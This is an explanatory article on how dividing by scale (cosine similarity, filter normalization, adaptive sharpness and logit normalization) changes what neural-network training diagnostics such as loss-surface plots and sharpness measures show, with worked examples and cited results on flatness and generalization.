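# How normalization by scale changes what training diagnostics show

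## What dividing by scale does to a measurement

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The intermediate values it computes are called activations. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Each step is based on the gradient, which gives how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. A training diagnostic is a number or plot that researchers compute from weights, activations or gradients to judge how training is going or what the network has learned.

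A gradient of length 40 could be large or small depending on the layer, the model and the stage of training, so researchers usually divide a diagnostic like this by some reference size before comparing it with anything. This is called normalizing the diagnostic. A normalization layer, by contrast, is a part of the network that rescales activations to a standard size while the network runs. The two interact, because a normalization layer can make the size of some weights irrelevant to the outputs while a diagnostic still depends on that size.

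### Length, direction and rank

A norm measures the size of a vector or matrix. The usual norm for vectors is the Euclidean norm, or ordinary length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The vector (3, 4) has length 5. The Frobenius norm applies the same calculation to all the entries of a matrix. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. A matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has Frobenius norm 5 and spectral norm 4. The two norms can differ much more than this. The 100-by-100 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, has Frobenius norm 10 and spectral norm 1.

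The simplest score for comparing two vectors is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It equals the length of one vector times the length of the other times the cosine of the angle between them. Dividing by both lengths leaves only the cosine, known as cosine similarity, which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (Kulkarni, 2026) gives the example of (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), whose cosine similarity is 0.8 and stays 0.8 when the second vector is made five times longer.

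Suppose a search has the query (1, 0) and two candidates, A = (3, 4) and B = (1, 0). The dot products are 3 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first by dot product. B ranks first by cosine similarity, which is 3/5 = 0.6 for A and 1 for B.

Either ranking can be right, depending on what the reader wants. Suppose the two coordinates count how often a document mentions each of two subjects, and the query is for the first. Document A mentions the first subject three times and the second four times. Document B mentions only the first subject, once. The dot product ranks A first, so it suits a reader who wants the document with the most on the subject, while a reader who wants the document most purely about the subject should use cosine, which ranks B first.

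The disagreement comes entirely from the candidates' lengths. Feng and Watanabe (2026) prove in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?* that the length of a fixed query cannot change a ranking, because it multiplies every score by the same number.

Kendall rank correlation measures how much two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1. Suppose there is a third candidate, C = (0, 1), which scores 0 on both measures. The dot product gives the order A, B, C and cosine gives B, A, C. They agree on two pairs out of three, so the Kendall correlation is (2 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. Dividing all the scores in a list by the same positive number leaves the correlation unchanged because it preserves their order,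 but cosine divides each score by a number that depends on the candidate, which can change the order.

### Two ways to rescale weights without changing the function

A scale symmetry is a rescaling of weights that leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Two of them turn up constantly.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common building block that passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. If its input grows tenfold, so does its output. Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* that one can therefore multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing the network's output. For example, a unit with incoming weight 3 and outgoing weight 5 turns an input of 2 into max(0, 6) × 5 = 30. With weights 30 and 0.5, it gives max(0, 60) × 0.5 = 30. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) state the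 rule for any positive factor in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) add in *Neural Mechanics* that if the unit has a bias, a constant added to its input, the bias must be multiplied by the same factor as the incoming weights.

The other symmetry comes from normalization layers and needs no compensating change in the next layer. Batch normalization takes the values of one unit over a batch of inputs, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. For example, the values 2 and 6 become −1 and 1. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 changes the values to 20 and 60, which also become −1 and 1. The output is the same for every positive multiple of the weights. Van Laarhoven (2017) concluded from this, in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, that penalizing large weights in such a network does not make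 the learned function any simpler.

Which weights can be rescaled without changing the output depends on the type of normalization layer. Layer normalization and its simpler relative RMSNorm compute a single scale from all the units in a layer. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) shows that, with either method, rescaling the whole weight matrix doesn't change the normalized output, but rescaling a single unit's weights does.

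Transformers, the architecture of today's language models, have other pairs of matrices that can trade scale. Their attention heads compare positions in a text using a query matrix and a key matrix, and only the product of the two affects the result. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) lists which trades are exact. In the table below, SwiGLU and GELU are alternatives to ReLU, and c is any positive number.

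| Component | Change that leaves the output the same |
|---|---|
| ReLU unit | Incoming weights and bias times c, outgoing weights divided by c |
| Attention, query and key matrices | One times c, the other divided by c |
| Attention, value and output matrices | One times c, the other divided by c |
| SwiGLU, "up" and "down" matrices | One times c, the other divided by c |
| GELU layer | No such trade is exact |
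| Batch normalization | Incoming weights and bias of any one unit times c |
| Layer normalization, RMSNorm | The whole incoming matrix, with any biases, times c |

The paired trades are exact apart from rounding, but the symmetry of normalization layers is slightly looser in practice. These layers add a small constant to the divisor for numerical stability, and the symmetry holds only where that constant is negligible, as *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) notes. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) gives other reasons the symmetry is inexact, including residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The deviation can be small. In an experiment in *Weight Clustering Reveals the Importance of Relative Rank in Large Language Models* (2026), halving the weights of one middle layer left the next block's normalized activations at a cosine similarity of at least 0.98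 with the originals.

These rescalings leave the network's function the same, but they change its gradients, the curvature of the loss and later training. When Kim rescaled matrix pairs in a saved model of 124 million parameters, its validation loss hardly changed. After further training, however, its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) ended 3.78 points above that of an untouched copy. A diagnostic of how a network will train next can therefore legitimately include weight size, even though weight size can be a nuisance in a diagnostic of what the network computes now.

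### Four kinds of division

Cosine similarity, for example, divides each vector by its own norm, so every vector has length 1 and only its direction remains. Kulkarni warns against doing this by habit, because a weak and a strong response to a medical treatment may have the same pattern across measurements but very different significance.

Dividing by the size of the weights turns an absolute change into a relative one. An update of length 0.1 is 10% of the length of a weight vector of length 1, but only 0.1% of the length of a vector of length 100. If a scale symmetry allows the weights to have either length without changing the outputs, the relative measurement is usually more sensible. Li and colleagues use the same idea in their plots, where they scale each random perturbation to the size of the weights it changes.

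Dividing scores by their total or maximum expresses each one as a share of that number and removes the overall amount. Scores of 2, 1 and 1 divided by their total become 50%, 25% and 25%, and so do scores of 200, 100 and 100. Each share also depends on the other scores. If the scores go from 2, 1, 1 to 6, 1, 1, the second item's share of the total falls from 25% to 12.5% although its score is unchanged. This problem is worse with a maximum, because one extreme value sets the scale for everything else.

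A null baseline is the score a diagnostic gives when there is no real relationship to find. Normalizing by it usually means subtracting it from the measured score, then dividing by the difference between a perfect score and the baseline. An accuracy of 60% on a test with two equally likely answers becomes (60 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.2. With ten equally likely answers, the same accuracy becomes (60 − 10)/(100 − 10) ≈ 0.56.

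### Three outcomes and how to tell them apart

A confound is something that affects a diagnostic but isn't what the diagnostic is meant to measure. Normalization can remove a confound, so that a misleading difference disappears. It can also create a false signal, which is a difference or similarity that comes only from the divisor, or hide a real signal when the information was in the size it divides out. Any of these can make a plot look cleaner, so telling them apart takes outside evidence.

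*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) tests whether weight scale affects the ranking of attention heads by gradient size, where a larger gradient is taken to mark a more important head. Kim multiplied each head's query matrix by some factor, divided its key matrix by the same factor, confirmed that the predictions had not changed, and ranked the heads again. Across 66 such audits of language classifiers, the median overlap between the two lists of top three heads was one head. The raw ranking therefore depended on how scale was split between the two matrices. When Kim balanced the paired matrices to a standard relative size before ranking, both versions of each model led to identical decisions, as expected if scale was the confound. The imbalance in released models is mild, and balancing eight public checkpoints took factors between 0.837 and 1.077. But rankings shifted even under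 the gentlest rescalings in the study, and common compression tools rescale weights in this way.

Passing this test is necessary and nowhere near sufficient. A diagnostic that always returned the number 7 would pass it.

An intervention is a stricter test of a diagnostic, because it changes the network and checks whether the predicted consequence follows. If gradient size marks importance, removing the lowest-ranked heads should do little harm. In the most extreme of Kim's pruning experiments, the rankings from two versions of one sentiment classifier differed on four of the 22 heads to remove. One pruned model kept an accuracy of 94.84%, while the other fell to 50.92%, about chance for a two-way task.

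Changes that preserve a model's function can also be used to detect false signals created by normalization. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) studied recommender models that learn a vector for each user and each item and predict interest from their dot product. Under one common training objective, multiplying a coordinate of every user vector by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of every item vector by 10 changes neither the predictions nor the training loss. For example, a user vector (2, 1) and an item vector (1, 1) have a dot product of 3 and a cosine of 0.95. Rescaling the second coordinate turns them into (2, 10) and (1, 0.1), which still have a dot product of 3 but a cosine of 0.29. For one version of the model, the paper found a rescaling of this kind that makes the cosine between every pair of different items exactly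 zero.

In *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) replies that the problem comes from normalizing after training, and that cosine is well defined if the item vectors are held at length 1 during training. This is mostly right, though the proof needs a sufficiently varied set of items. With only two items, at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), a permitted rescaling can move them to (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5). Both still have length 1, but their cosine has changed from 0 to 0.5. When there are many items spread over many directions, no permitted rescaling can change the cosines and keep every item at length 1. Even then, the unique cosine may not be correct, and checking that requires a known ground truth. Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and found that how well cosine recovered the clusters varied greatly with the choice of scaling, even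 on the same data.

Ground truth can also reveal a useful signal that normalization hides. Feng and Watanabe trained Contriever, a text-retrieval model, without fixing the lengths of its document vectors, and scored its rankings against relevance labels. The model scored 33.4 when the ranking used length and 27.3 when cosine divided it out, so length carried information about relevance. In a small Qwen language model trained on 503,000 examples, length had not come to track relevance, and keeping it made retrieval worse. The formula for cosine is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine whether length carries useful information.

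A null baseline shows whether a measured cosine needs explaining. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in absolute value, which is 0.71 in two dimensions and 0.03 in a thousand. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable in two dimensions but more than nine times the chance level in a thousand. The baseline also has to resemble the data. If all the vectors share a common offset, even unrelated pairs will have cosines well above 1/√d, so shuffling which vector is paired with which gives a fairer baseline.

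## Loss-surface plots: how weight size made minima look sharp or flat

The loss depends on every weight in a network, often millions of them, so nobody can draw the whole surface. A loss-surface plot shows a thin slice of it. The researcher starts from a trained network, picks a direction in weight space (a list with one number for each weight), adds some multiple of it to the weights and computes the loss. Doing this for many multiples gives a curve. If θ is the trained weights, δ the direction and α the multiple, the curve is

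f(α) = L(θ + αδ)

Adding a second direction, with its own multiplier, turns the curve into a surface, which usually appears as a contour map. Every point on the map needs its own pass over the data. A map of 51 by 51 points for a 56-layer image classifier took Li and colleagues about an hour on four graphics processors.

Researchers commonly choose the direction δ in one of two ways. For a random-direction plot, they draw each entry of δ from a Gaussian distribution. An interpolation plot shows the loss along the straight line between two trained networks, with one at α = 0 and the other at α = 1.

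People mostly use these plots to judge sharpness. A minimum, here the low-loss point where training ended, looks sharp if the curve climbs steeply on either side of it and flat if the curve stays low. People care about sharpness because of an old hypothesis that models at flat minima generalize better, meaning they make fewer errors on new data. One argument for it, given in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025), is that a flat minimum is a simpler solution because it tolerates rounding and can therefore be stored with fewer digits.

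### Why a fixed step means more to small weights

Suppose a unit has incoming weights (3, 4) and is followed by batch normalization, so that only the direction of the weights affects the output. A step of (0.4, −0.3), which has length 0.5 and is at right angles to the weights, turns the weight vector by about 6 degrees. Shrinking the weights to (0.3, 0.4) doesn't change the outputs, but the same step now turns the vector by 45 degrees. The loss will usually rise much more, so the minimum will look sharper.

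Li and colleagues found that this had happened in practice. They trained a 9-layer VGG network, a standard design for image classifiers, on the CIFAR-10 image collection, once with batches of 128 images and once with batches of 8192. In an interpolation plot between the two results, the small-batch minimum looked wide and the large-batch minimum looked sharp. This agreed with the common view at the time that large batches generalize badly because they lead to sharp minima.

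They repeated the experiment with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, and the picture reversed.

| Weight decay | Batch size | Final weights | Look of the minimum | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | Larger | Wide | 7.37% |
| None | 8192 | Smaller | Sharp | 11.07% |
| 0.0005 | 128 | Smaller | Sharp | 6.00% |
| 0.0005 | 8192 | Larger | Flat | 10.19% |

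The apparent sharpness tracked the size of the weights rather than test error, which was lower for the small batch both times. The weights differed in size because the small-batch network was updated more often. All runs made the same number of passes over the 50,000 training images, but a pass takes 391 updates with batches of 128 and only 7 with batches of 8192. Without weight decay, the weights grow a little with every update, so the small-batch network ended up with larger weights. With weight decay, each update also shrinks the weights, so it ended up with smaller ones. When Li and colleagues plotted the norm of the weights against updates instead of passes, it changed at the same rate for both batch sizes.

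Interpolation plots are especially vulnerable to this effect of weight size because they apply the same step, a fraction of the difference between the two networks, at both ends of the line. The network with smaller weights therefore tends to look sharper.

The reversal alone doesn't prove that weight size was responsible, because weight decay also changed what the networks learned. For example, the small-batch error fell from 7.37% to 6.00%. A better test is to divide weight size out of the plot and see how much of the difference remains.

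### Filter normalization

Li and colleagues did this with a method they called filter normalization. A filter is the group of weights that produces one output channel of a convolutional layer, or one unit of an ordinary layer. The method starts with a random Gaussian direction d and splits it into pieces that match the filters. It then divides each piece by its own length and multiplies it by the length of the matching filter. For filter j in layer i, the replacement is

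d(i, j) ← d(i, j) / ‖d(i, j)‖ × ‖θ(i, j)‖

where the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm. After this, α is a relative distance, and α = 0.1 moves every filter by 10% of its own length. In the earlier example, the random piece (0.8, −0.6) becomes (4, −3) for the weights (3, 4) and (0.4, −0.3) for the weights (0.3, 0.4). A step of α = 0.1 then turns both vectors by about 6 degrees, so the two identical networks get identical plots.

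With filter-normalized random directions, most of the difference in sharpness between the batch sizes disappeared. The large-batch minima still looked sharper, with and without weight decay, "although not dramatically so", and the sharper minima now had the higher test errors. The plots were also repeatable, since ten random directions gave curves of very similar shape for each network.

The paper's appendix compares this with two alternatives. Without normalization, flatness showed no consistent relation to test error, and the plots' appearance depended heavily on the range chosen for α. Layer-wise normalization makes the perturbation of each layer as long as that layer's weights, but doesn't control how much of it goes to each filter. Suppose a layer has two filters with the same number of weights, one of length 5 and the other of length 0.5. The layer's total length is about 5.02, so a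 typical random direction scaled to that length has a length of about 5.02/√2 ≈ 3.55 in each filter. At α = 0.1, the perturbation is about 7% of the long filter's length and 71% of the short one's.

Symmetry gives a good reason to normalize by filter rather than by layer, but the experimental evidence is thin. Li and colleagues show only one case where the layer-wise method fails. They trained two networks with Adam and batches of 128, and the one with 7.80% test error looked flatter than the one with 7.44%. That difference is 36 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, or about one standard error of the difference if the two error rates are independent.

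Using the match with test error to choose the normalization is also somewhat circular. If flat minima don't always generalize better, the minimum with lower test error shouldn't always look flatter in a correct plot.

Larger differences remained between architectures. A 56-layer residual network had smooth, nearly convex contours and a test error of 5.89%. Removing its residual (skip) connections made the surface look chaotic and raised the test error to 13.31%. A random slice can look convex when the full surface isn't, because its curvature is a weighted average over many directions. Li and colleagues therefore computed the most negative and most positive curvatures of the full surface at each point on the map. The chaotic regions contained strong negative curvature and the smooth ones had hardly any, so the shapes weren't an artifact of the slice.

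The link to generalization is weaker here than it appears from the two test errors, because the network without skip connections also fit its training data poorly. Its training error was 6.49%, compared with 0.05% for the network with skip connections. A smaller learning rate cut its training error to 0.70% and its test error to 10.83%.

### Symmetries that filter normalization leaves in place

Filter normalization fully removes the effect of a filter's scale on the plot when that filter feeds into batch normalization. It also removes the effect of multiplying one ReLU layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's weights by the same constant, because all the filters in a layer then change length by the same factor.

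Filter normalization doesn't correct for the same rescaling when it is applied to a single unit. Suppose a filter in the next layer has weights (3, 4), and the 3 multiplies the output of unit A. If A's incoming weights and bias are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weights are divided by 10, the function stays the same. The filter becomes (0.3, 4), but its length only falls from 5 to 4.01. A step of α = 0.1 spread evenly over the two weights therefore changes the first weight by 95%, compared with 12% before the rescaling. Batch normalization doesn't prevent this, because it multiplies each normalized value by a trainable number and adds another, and both numbers can be rescaled against the next layer's weights in the same way. Li and colleagues held these two numbers fixed in their random-direction plots.

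Weights on unused inputs cause a different problem. Fan and colleagues note that an image classifier may ignore some pixels, so the weights attached to those pixels can take any value without affecting the loss. For example, a filter might have weights (1, 1, 0) and a third input that is always zero. Changing the third weight to 10 doesn't change the output, but it makes the filter's norm about seven times as large. Filter normalization then perturbs the two useful weights about seven times as much, which makes the minimum look sharper.

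Scaling each weight's perturbation by that weight alone would avoid this, but a weight of zero would never be perturbed. Fan and colleagues illustrate the flaw with the same weights, (1, 1, 0). The third weight would stay at zero, so if the third input matters, the plot won't show it.

Filter normalization has a version of this flaw when a whole filter is zero. *Intriguing Properties of Dynamic Sampling Networks* (2025) studies image networks with an extra branch that shifts where each layer samples its input. That branch's weights start at zero, so a plot with the usual normalization would leave those layers out. The paper instead used gradient updates to choose its directions, and varied the branch's weights separately from the rest. The loss behaved differently for the two groups, and far from the trained network it levelled off along the branch's weights.

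### Does the normalized plot predict generalization?

Bain (2021), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Winning Lottery Tickets*, used filter-normalized plots and found a different relation between sharpness and test performance. Bain trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, on pictures of clothing with five batch sizes between 2 and 16,000. The smallest batches gave shallow, flat minima. As the batch size grew, the minima became deeper and sharper, then shallow and flat again. Performance was best at batch sizes between 160 and 1,600, not at the flat ends of the range.

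The same paper compared two ways of pruning a network, or permanently setting some of its weights to zero. One removed the smallest weights over repeated rounds of training, which can leave a sparse network that still trains well, called a winning lottery ticket. The other removed weights at random. At the end of pruning, with about 3% of the weights left, the randomly pruned networks were 16 percentage points less accurate than the others, but their loss surfaces were very flat.

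Bain's results are good evidence against treating flatness alone as a sign of generalization, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that, among networks that fit their training data about equally well, flatter ones generalize better. A network that has learned almost nothing can have a very flat surface because it has little performance to lose. Bain similarly suggests that random pruning left the networks in regions where the gradients were too small for training to make progress. Bain also judged the shapes by eye, from the loss on 250 test images.

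Fan and colleagues measured flatness numerically instead of plotting it. From each trained network, they followed 500 random directions, scaled by filter length, until the training loss passed a threshold, and used the distances to estimate the volume of the low-loss region. They then compared networks trained on different amounts of data, measuring them all on the loss surface of the same small dataset. For handwritten digits, networks trained on all 60,000 examples had sharper minima, with much smaller low-loss regions, than networks trained on 60 examples, but generalized far better.

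Varying the batch size on fixed data restored the usual pattern, in which small batches gave larger regions and higher test accuracy. So even with the same normalization, the relation between flatness and generalization depended on what made the minima differ.

Fan and colleagues also repeated the digit experiment without filter normalization. The trends were the same but varied more between runs, and the regions still shrank with more training data, though more slowly. They fitted a power law to the largest distance a network could move before the loss on its own training set passed the threshold. With normalization the exponent was −0.1835, so ten times more data cut the distance by about 34%. Without it the exponent was −0.0863, a cut of about 18%. We would expect this difference if networks trained on more data had longer filters, because dividing by a larger number makes the same distance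 look shorter.

People still read the plots in the older way. *LoopCTR* (2026), a paper on predicting which items users will click, presents filter-normalized maps for models that run through their layers one, two or three times during training. The low-loss region is broader with more loops, and the paper offers this as a geometric explanation for better performance. The maps are compatible with that explanation but, given the results of Bain and of Fan and colleagues, can't establish it.

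### Losses that explode

Filter normalization can also fail to give a readable plot. Gabdullin (2024), in *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes*, tested it on six kinds of image network and found that in some of them the loss still rose so high that it hid everything else on the map. This happened with LeNet, AlexNet and SqueezeNet in both training and evaluation mode, and with ResNet only in evaluation mode. It did not happen with MobileNet or a vision transformer in either mode.

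In training mode, batch normalization computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch. In evaluation mode, it uses averages stored during training, which no longer fit once the plot has changed the weights. A random perturbation is nearly at right angles to the filter it changes, so adding one that is α times as long as the filter makes the filter about √(1 + α²) times as long. Batch normalization divides out this growth in training mode, but in evaluation mode it passes the growth on to the next layer, so it compounds from layer to layer. This can't be the whole explanation, because MobileNet also has batch normalization and didn't explode.

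Distance from the trained weights matters a lot here. Gabdullin's coefficients ran from −20 to 20, while Li and colleagues plotted their VGG networks from −1 to 1. At α = 1 the filters grow by a factor of about 1.4, but at α = 20 they grow by a factor of 20, which over ten layers could multiply the activations by about 10 trillion. Gabdullin accepts that the wide range may partly explain why it didn't help to leave the batch normalization parameters unperturbed, as Li and colleagues did. The finding is a good reason for caution when plotting far from the trained weights, particularly in evaluation mode, but it is only weak evidence about the close-up comparisons for which Li and colleagues designed the method.

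### Language models

Recent studies of language models mostly use raw Gaussian directions, without filter normalization. Whether this is a problem depends on the comparison.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, plotted benchmark scores instead of the usual loss. Along random directions, the scores stayed almost constant up to some distance and then collapsed. Along the worst direction they could find, the scores collapsed almost at once. The steps in both cases had the same length and started from the same weights, so weight size can't explain the difference, and the comparison needed no normalization.

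Chen and colleagues also found that the flat region gets wider as models get larger. This comparison is less reliable, because the same raw step may be a different fraction of the weights' size in each model. They rescale the vertical axis so that every benchmark runs from its lowest to its highest value. This makes benchmarks with different ranges easier to compare, but it makes large and small drops in score look equally deep. The paper gives the raw scores separately.

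Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed models of 93 and 170 million parameters through training in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* They plotted the loss along the same raw random direction at every checkpoint. The surface was sharp at first and widened early in training. Later, runs with small batches had wider minima than runs with large batches. They cite Li and colleagues to support the reliability of random-direction plots, but Li and colleagues had argued that raw directions can't be used to compare two minima.

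The raw plot may still be the right one for the early widening, because the optimizer also takes its steps in raw weight space, and a step that is too long for the local curvature makes training unstable. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this instability by raising the learning rate to its peak within 16 updates. The loss spiked and then stalled, and higher peak rates made the spikes worse. If small weights helped make the surface sharp, they also contributed to the instability.

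The batch-size result is harder to interpret. All the runs made 20,480 updates, so the small-batch runs didn't have the extra updates that misled earlier researchers. But batch size could affect the final weights in other ways. The paper also measures the largest curvatures of the loss, but these don't rule out an effect of weight size, because curvature also falls as weights grow in a network whose output doesn't depend on their scale. Plotting the same checkpoints with filter-normalized directions, or comparing their weight norms, would help show whether weight size explains the result.

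In models of 60 to 350 million parameters, *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training with five low-rank methods, which save memory by restricting the weights or their updates to simpler matrices. Ordinary training gave sharper minima than the low-rank methods when averaged over 100 raw random directions, but it generally gave flatter ones along the direction that each weight matrix stretches most.

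The two plots differ in scale as well as direction, but Shivagunde and colleagues attribute the reversal to direction. The random steps have the same typical length for every model. Steps along the strongest direction are proportional in length to the matrix's spectral norm, so α = 0.1 always changes that norm by 10%. The norm was about 3 for the low-rank method GaLore and reached about 40 for another, Fira, in the largest models, so the same α moved Fira's weights up to 13 times as far. Testing both kinds of direction with both scalings would show how much of the reversal comes from direction and how much from scale.

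## Sharpness and generalization: rescaling weights and rescaling outputs

A loss-surface plot shows sharpness along one or two directions. To compare dozens of networks, researchers need a single measure of sharpness for each. Most of these measures come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. A small step δ away from a minimum raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian at that minimum.

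The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is the total curvature over all directions. Researchers use both as measures of sharpness.

Worst-case sharpness needs no second derivatives. It is the largest rise in loss that any step of length ρ or less can cause:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

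Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in loss when the weights move a distance of at most ρ. At a minimum of the loss, for small ρ, it is about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Average-case sharpness is the mean rise in loss when random noise disturbs the weights. For Gaussian noise with a small standard deviation ρ on each weight, the mean rise is about ½ρ² times the trace of the Hessian.

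### Why rescaling can make any minimum sharp

Take a network with only two weights, which turns an input x into θ1θ2x, and train it on a single example with input 1 and target 1. With squared error, the loss is ½(θ1θ2 − 1)². Every pair of weights whose product is 1 is a minimum, and all these pairs compute the same function. At any of them the Hessian is

| | θ1 | θ2 |
|---|---|---|
| θ1 | θ2² | 1 |
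| θ2 | 1 | θ1² |

The Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and θ1² + θ2². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which the product θ1θ2 stays at 1. The other eigenvalue, which equals the trace, is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), although the two networks are the same function. Worst-case sharpness differs by about the same factor. With ρ = 0.1, the loss can rise by about 0.01 from (1, 1) and by about 0.5 from (10, 0.1).

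Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum of a ReLU network can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the loss, provided its Hessian isn't zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by α > 0 and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the loss unchanged. By the chain rule, this multiplies the second derivatives within the first of these layers by 1/α² and those within the next layer by α². At a minimum, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so if it is nonzero, it has at least one positive diagonal entry γ. If γ belongs to the first of these layers, it becomes γ/α². The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so a small enough α pushes both it and the trace past any chosen bound. If γ belongs to the next layer, a large enough α does the same.

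For worst-case sharpness, they shrink one layer until its weight vector has length at most ρ. A step of length ρ can then set the layer to zero, which makes the network give the same output for every input and usually makes the loss high.

Looking at more eigenvalues of the Hessian doesn't necessarily help. Dinh and colleagues show that rescaling the weights of a deep network can make many eigenvalues large at once. The number of large eigenvalues is at least the rank of the Hessian minus the number of weights in the smallest layer.

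In the two-weight example, rescaling can't make the minimum flatter than it is at (1, 1), because θ1² + θ2² is at least 2 whenever θ1θ2 = 1. But rescaling weights that feed into a normalization layer can give them any positive sharpness. For example, multiplying them by 10 divides their curvature by 100 without changing the network's output.

The theorem shows what rescaling could do, but not that ordinary training produces networks with badly mismatched scales. How much this confound matters in practice is therefore an empirical question.

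### Adaptive sharpness

The obvious repair is to measure each weight's change relative to that weight. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, studied a measure of this kind called adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues had proposed in 2021. It replaces the limit on δ with a limit on the relative step:

max over ‖δ / |w|‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ) − L(w)

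where the division is weight by weight. The norm can be Euclidean, or it can be the largest entry. With the largest entry and ρ = 0.002, every weight may change by up to 0.2% of its own size.

For small ρ, this amounts to multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the magnitudes of its two weights. In the two-weight example, all four entries become 1 because θ1θ2 = 1, so the largest eigenvalue is 2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

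To prove this in general, suppose that multiplying each weight w_i by a positive number c_i leaves the network's function unchanged for any weights. Each permitted step δ from w then corresponds to a step from the rescaled weights with entries c_iδ_i. The two steps have the same relative size, because c_iδ_i/(c_iw_i) = δ_i/w_i. The second step leads to the weights c_i(w_i + δ_i), which compute the same function as w + δ and so have the same loss. This pairs every permitted step from one network with one from the other, so the maximum loss over permitted steps is the same for both.

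This invariance covers rescaling a single ReLU unit, which filter normalization doesn't fully correct. It also covers rescaling weights that feed into normalization layers, and rescaling an attention head's query and key matrices by inverse factors. It holds only approximately for layers with GELU. As in loss-surface plots, a weight of exactly zero never moves.

### Why the outputs need rescaling too

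Adaptive sharpness has another problem in classifiers. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, multiplying all its logits by the same factor greater than 1 lowers this loss without changing any of its decisions.

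Suppose the correct class leads the only other class by 2. The loss is log(1 + e⁻²), or 0.127. A relative change that cuts the lead by 10% raises the loss by 0.026. If the last layer's weights are five times larger, the lead is 10, and the same 10% cut raises the loss by only 0.00008. The network looks more than 300 times flatter, but it makes the same decisions, and the 10% cut brings it just as close to a mistake as it did with the smaller weights.

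Adaptive sharpness can't correct for this because enlarging the logits does change the function: the probabilities become more extreme. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured sharpness with logit normalization, a method that Tsuzuku and colleagues had proposed in 2020. If f_i(x) is the logit for class i, K is the number of classes and m(x) is the mean of the logits for input x, the normalized logit is

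f_i(x) / √( (1/K) Σⱼ (f_j(x) − m(x))² )

Normalization divides the logits by their standard deviation. For the logits (4, 1, 1), the standard deviation is about 1.41, so they become (2.83, 0.71, 0.71). The logits (20, 5, 5) are five times as large and become the same values.

Because each input has its own divisor, this normalization removes differences in confidence between inputs as well as the overall scale. The logits (5, 4, 4) represent much less confidence than (4, 1, 1), but after normalization the winning class leads by 2.12 in both cases.

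### The 2023 tests

Andriushchenko and colleagues used both versions of adaptive sharpness to test whether flat minima generalize better in modern networks. They computed the Kendall rank correlation between sharpness and test error, comparing only networks with the same architecture and training set. A positive correlation means flatter networks tend to make fewer test errors, as the traditional view predicts.

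The table gives their correlations for worst-case sharpness, with a limit on the relative change of each weight.

| Networks | Step limit ρ | Without logit normalization | With logit normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers, ImageNet | 0.002 | −0.42 | 0.08 |
| 72 CLIP models, ImageNet | 0.002 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 50 BERT models, MNLI | 0.0005 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 200 ResNets, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | −0.36 | 0.30 |
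| 200 vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | −0.68 | −0.20 |

The 56 vision transformers were trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large image collection, with different settings, and their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. Without logit normalization, flatter networks tended to have higher test errors, but this relation disappeared when the logits were normalized. Normalized sharpness separated the networks trained with dropout or stochastic depth, two methods that randomly switch off parts of a network during training, from those trained without them. But this division didn't match the one between good and bad test errors.

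The reversal was even larger for average-case sharpness on the same 56 networks. At ρ = 0.05, the correlation was −0.55 without logit normalization and 0.46 with it. Only the normalization differed between the two calculations, so the size of the logits must account for much of the difference. The 0.46 is the best support in the ImageNet results for the idea that flat minima generalize better, but the same measure gave −0.11 in vision transformers pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

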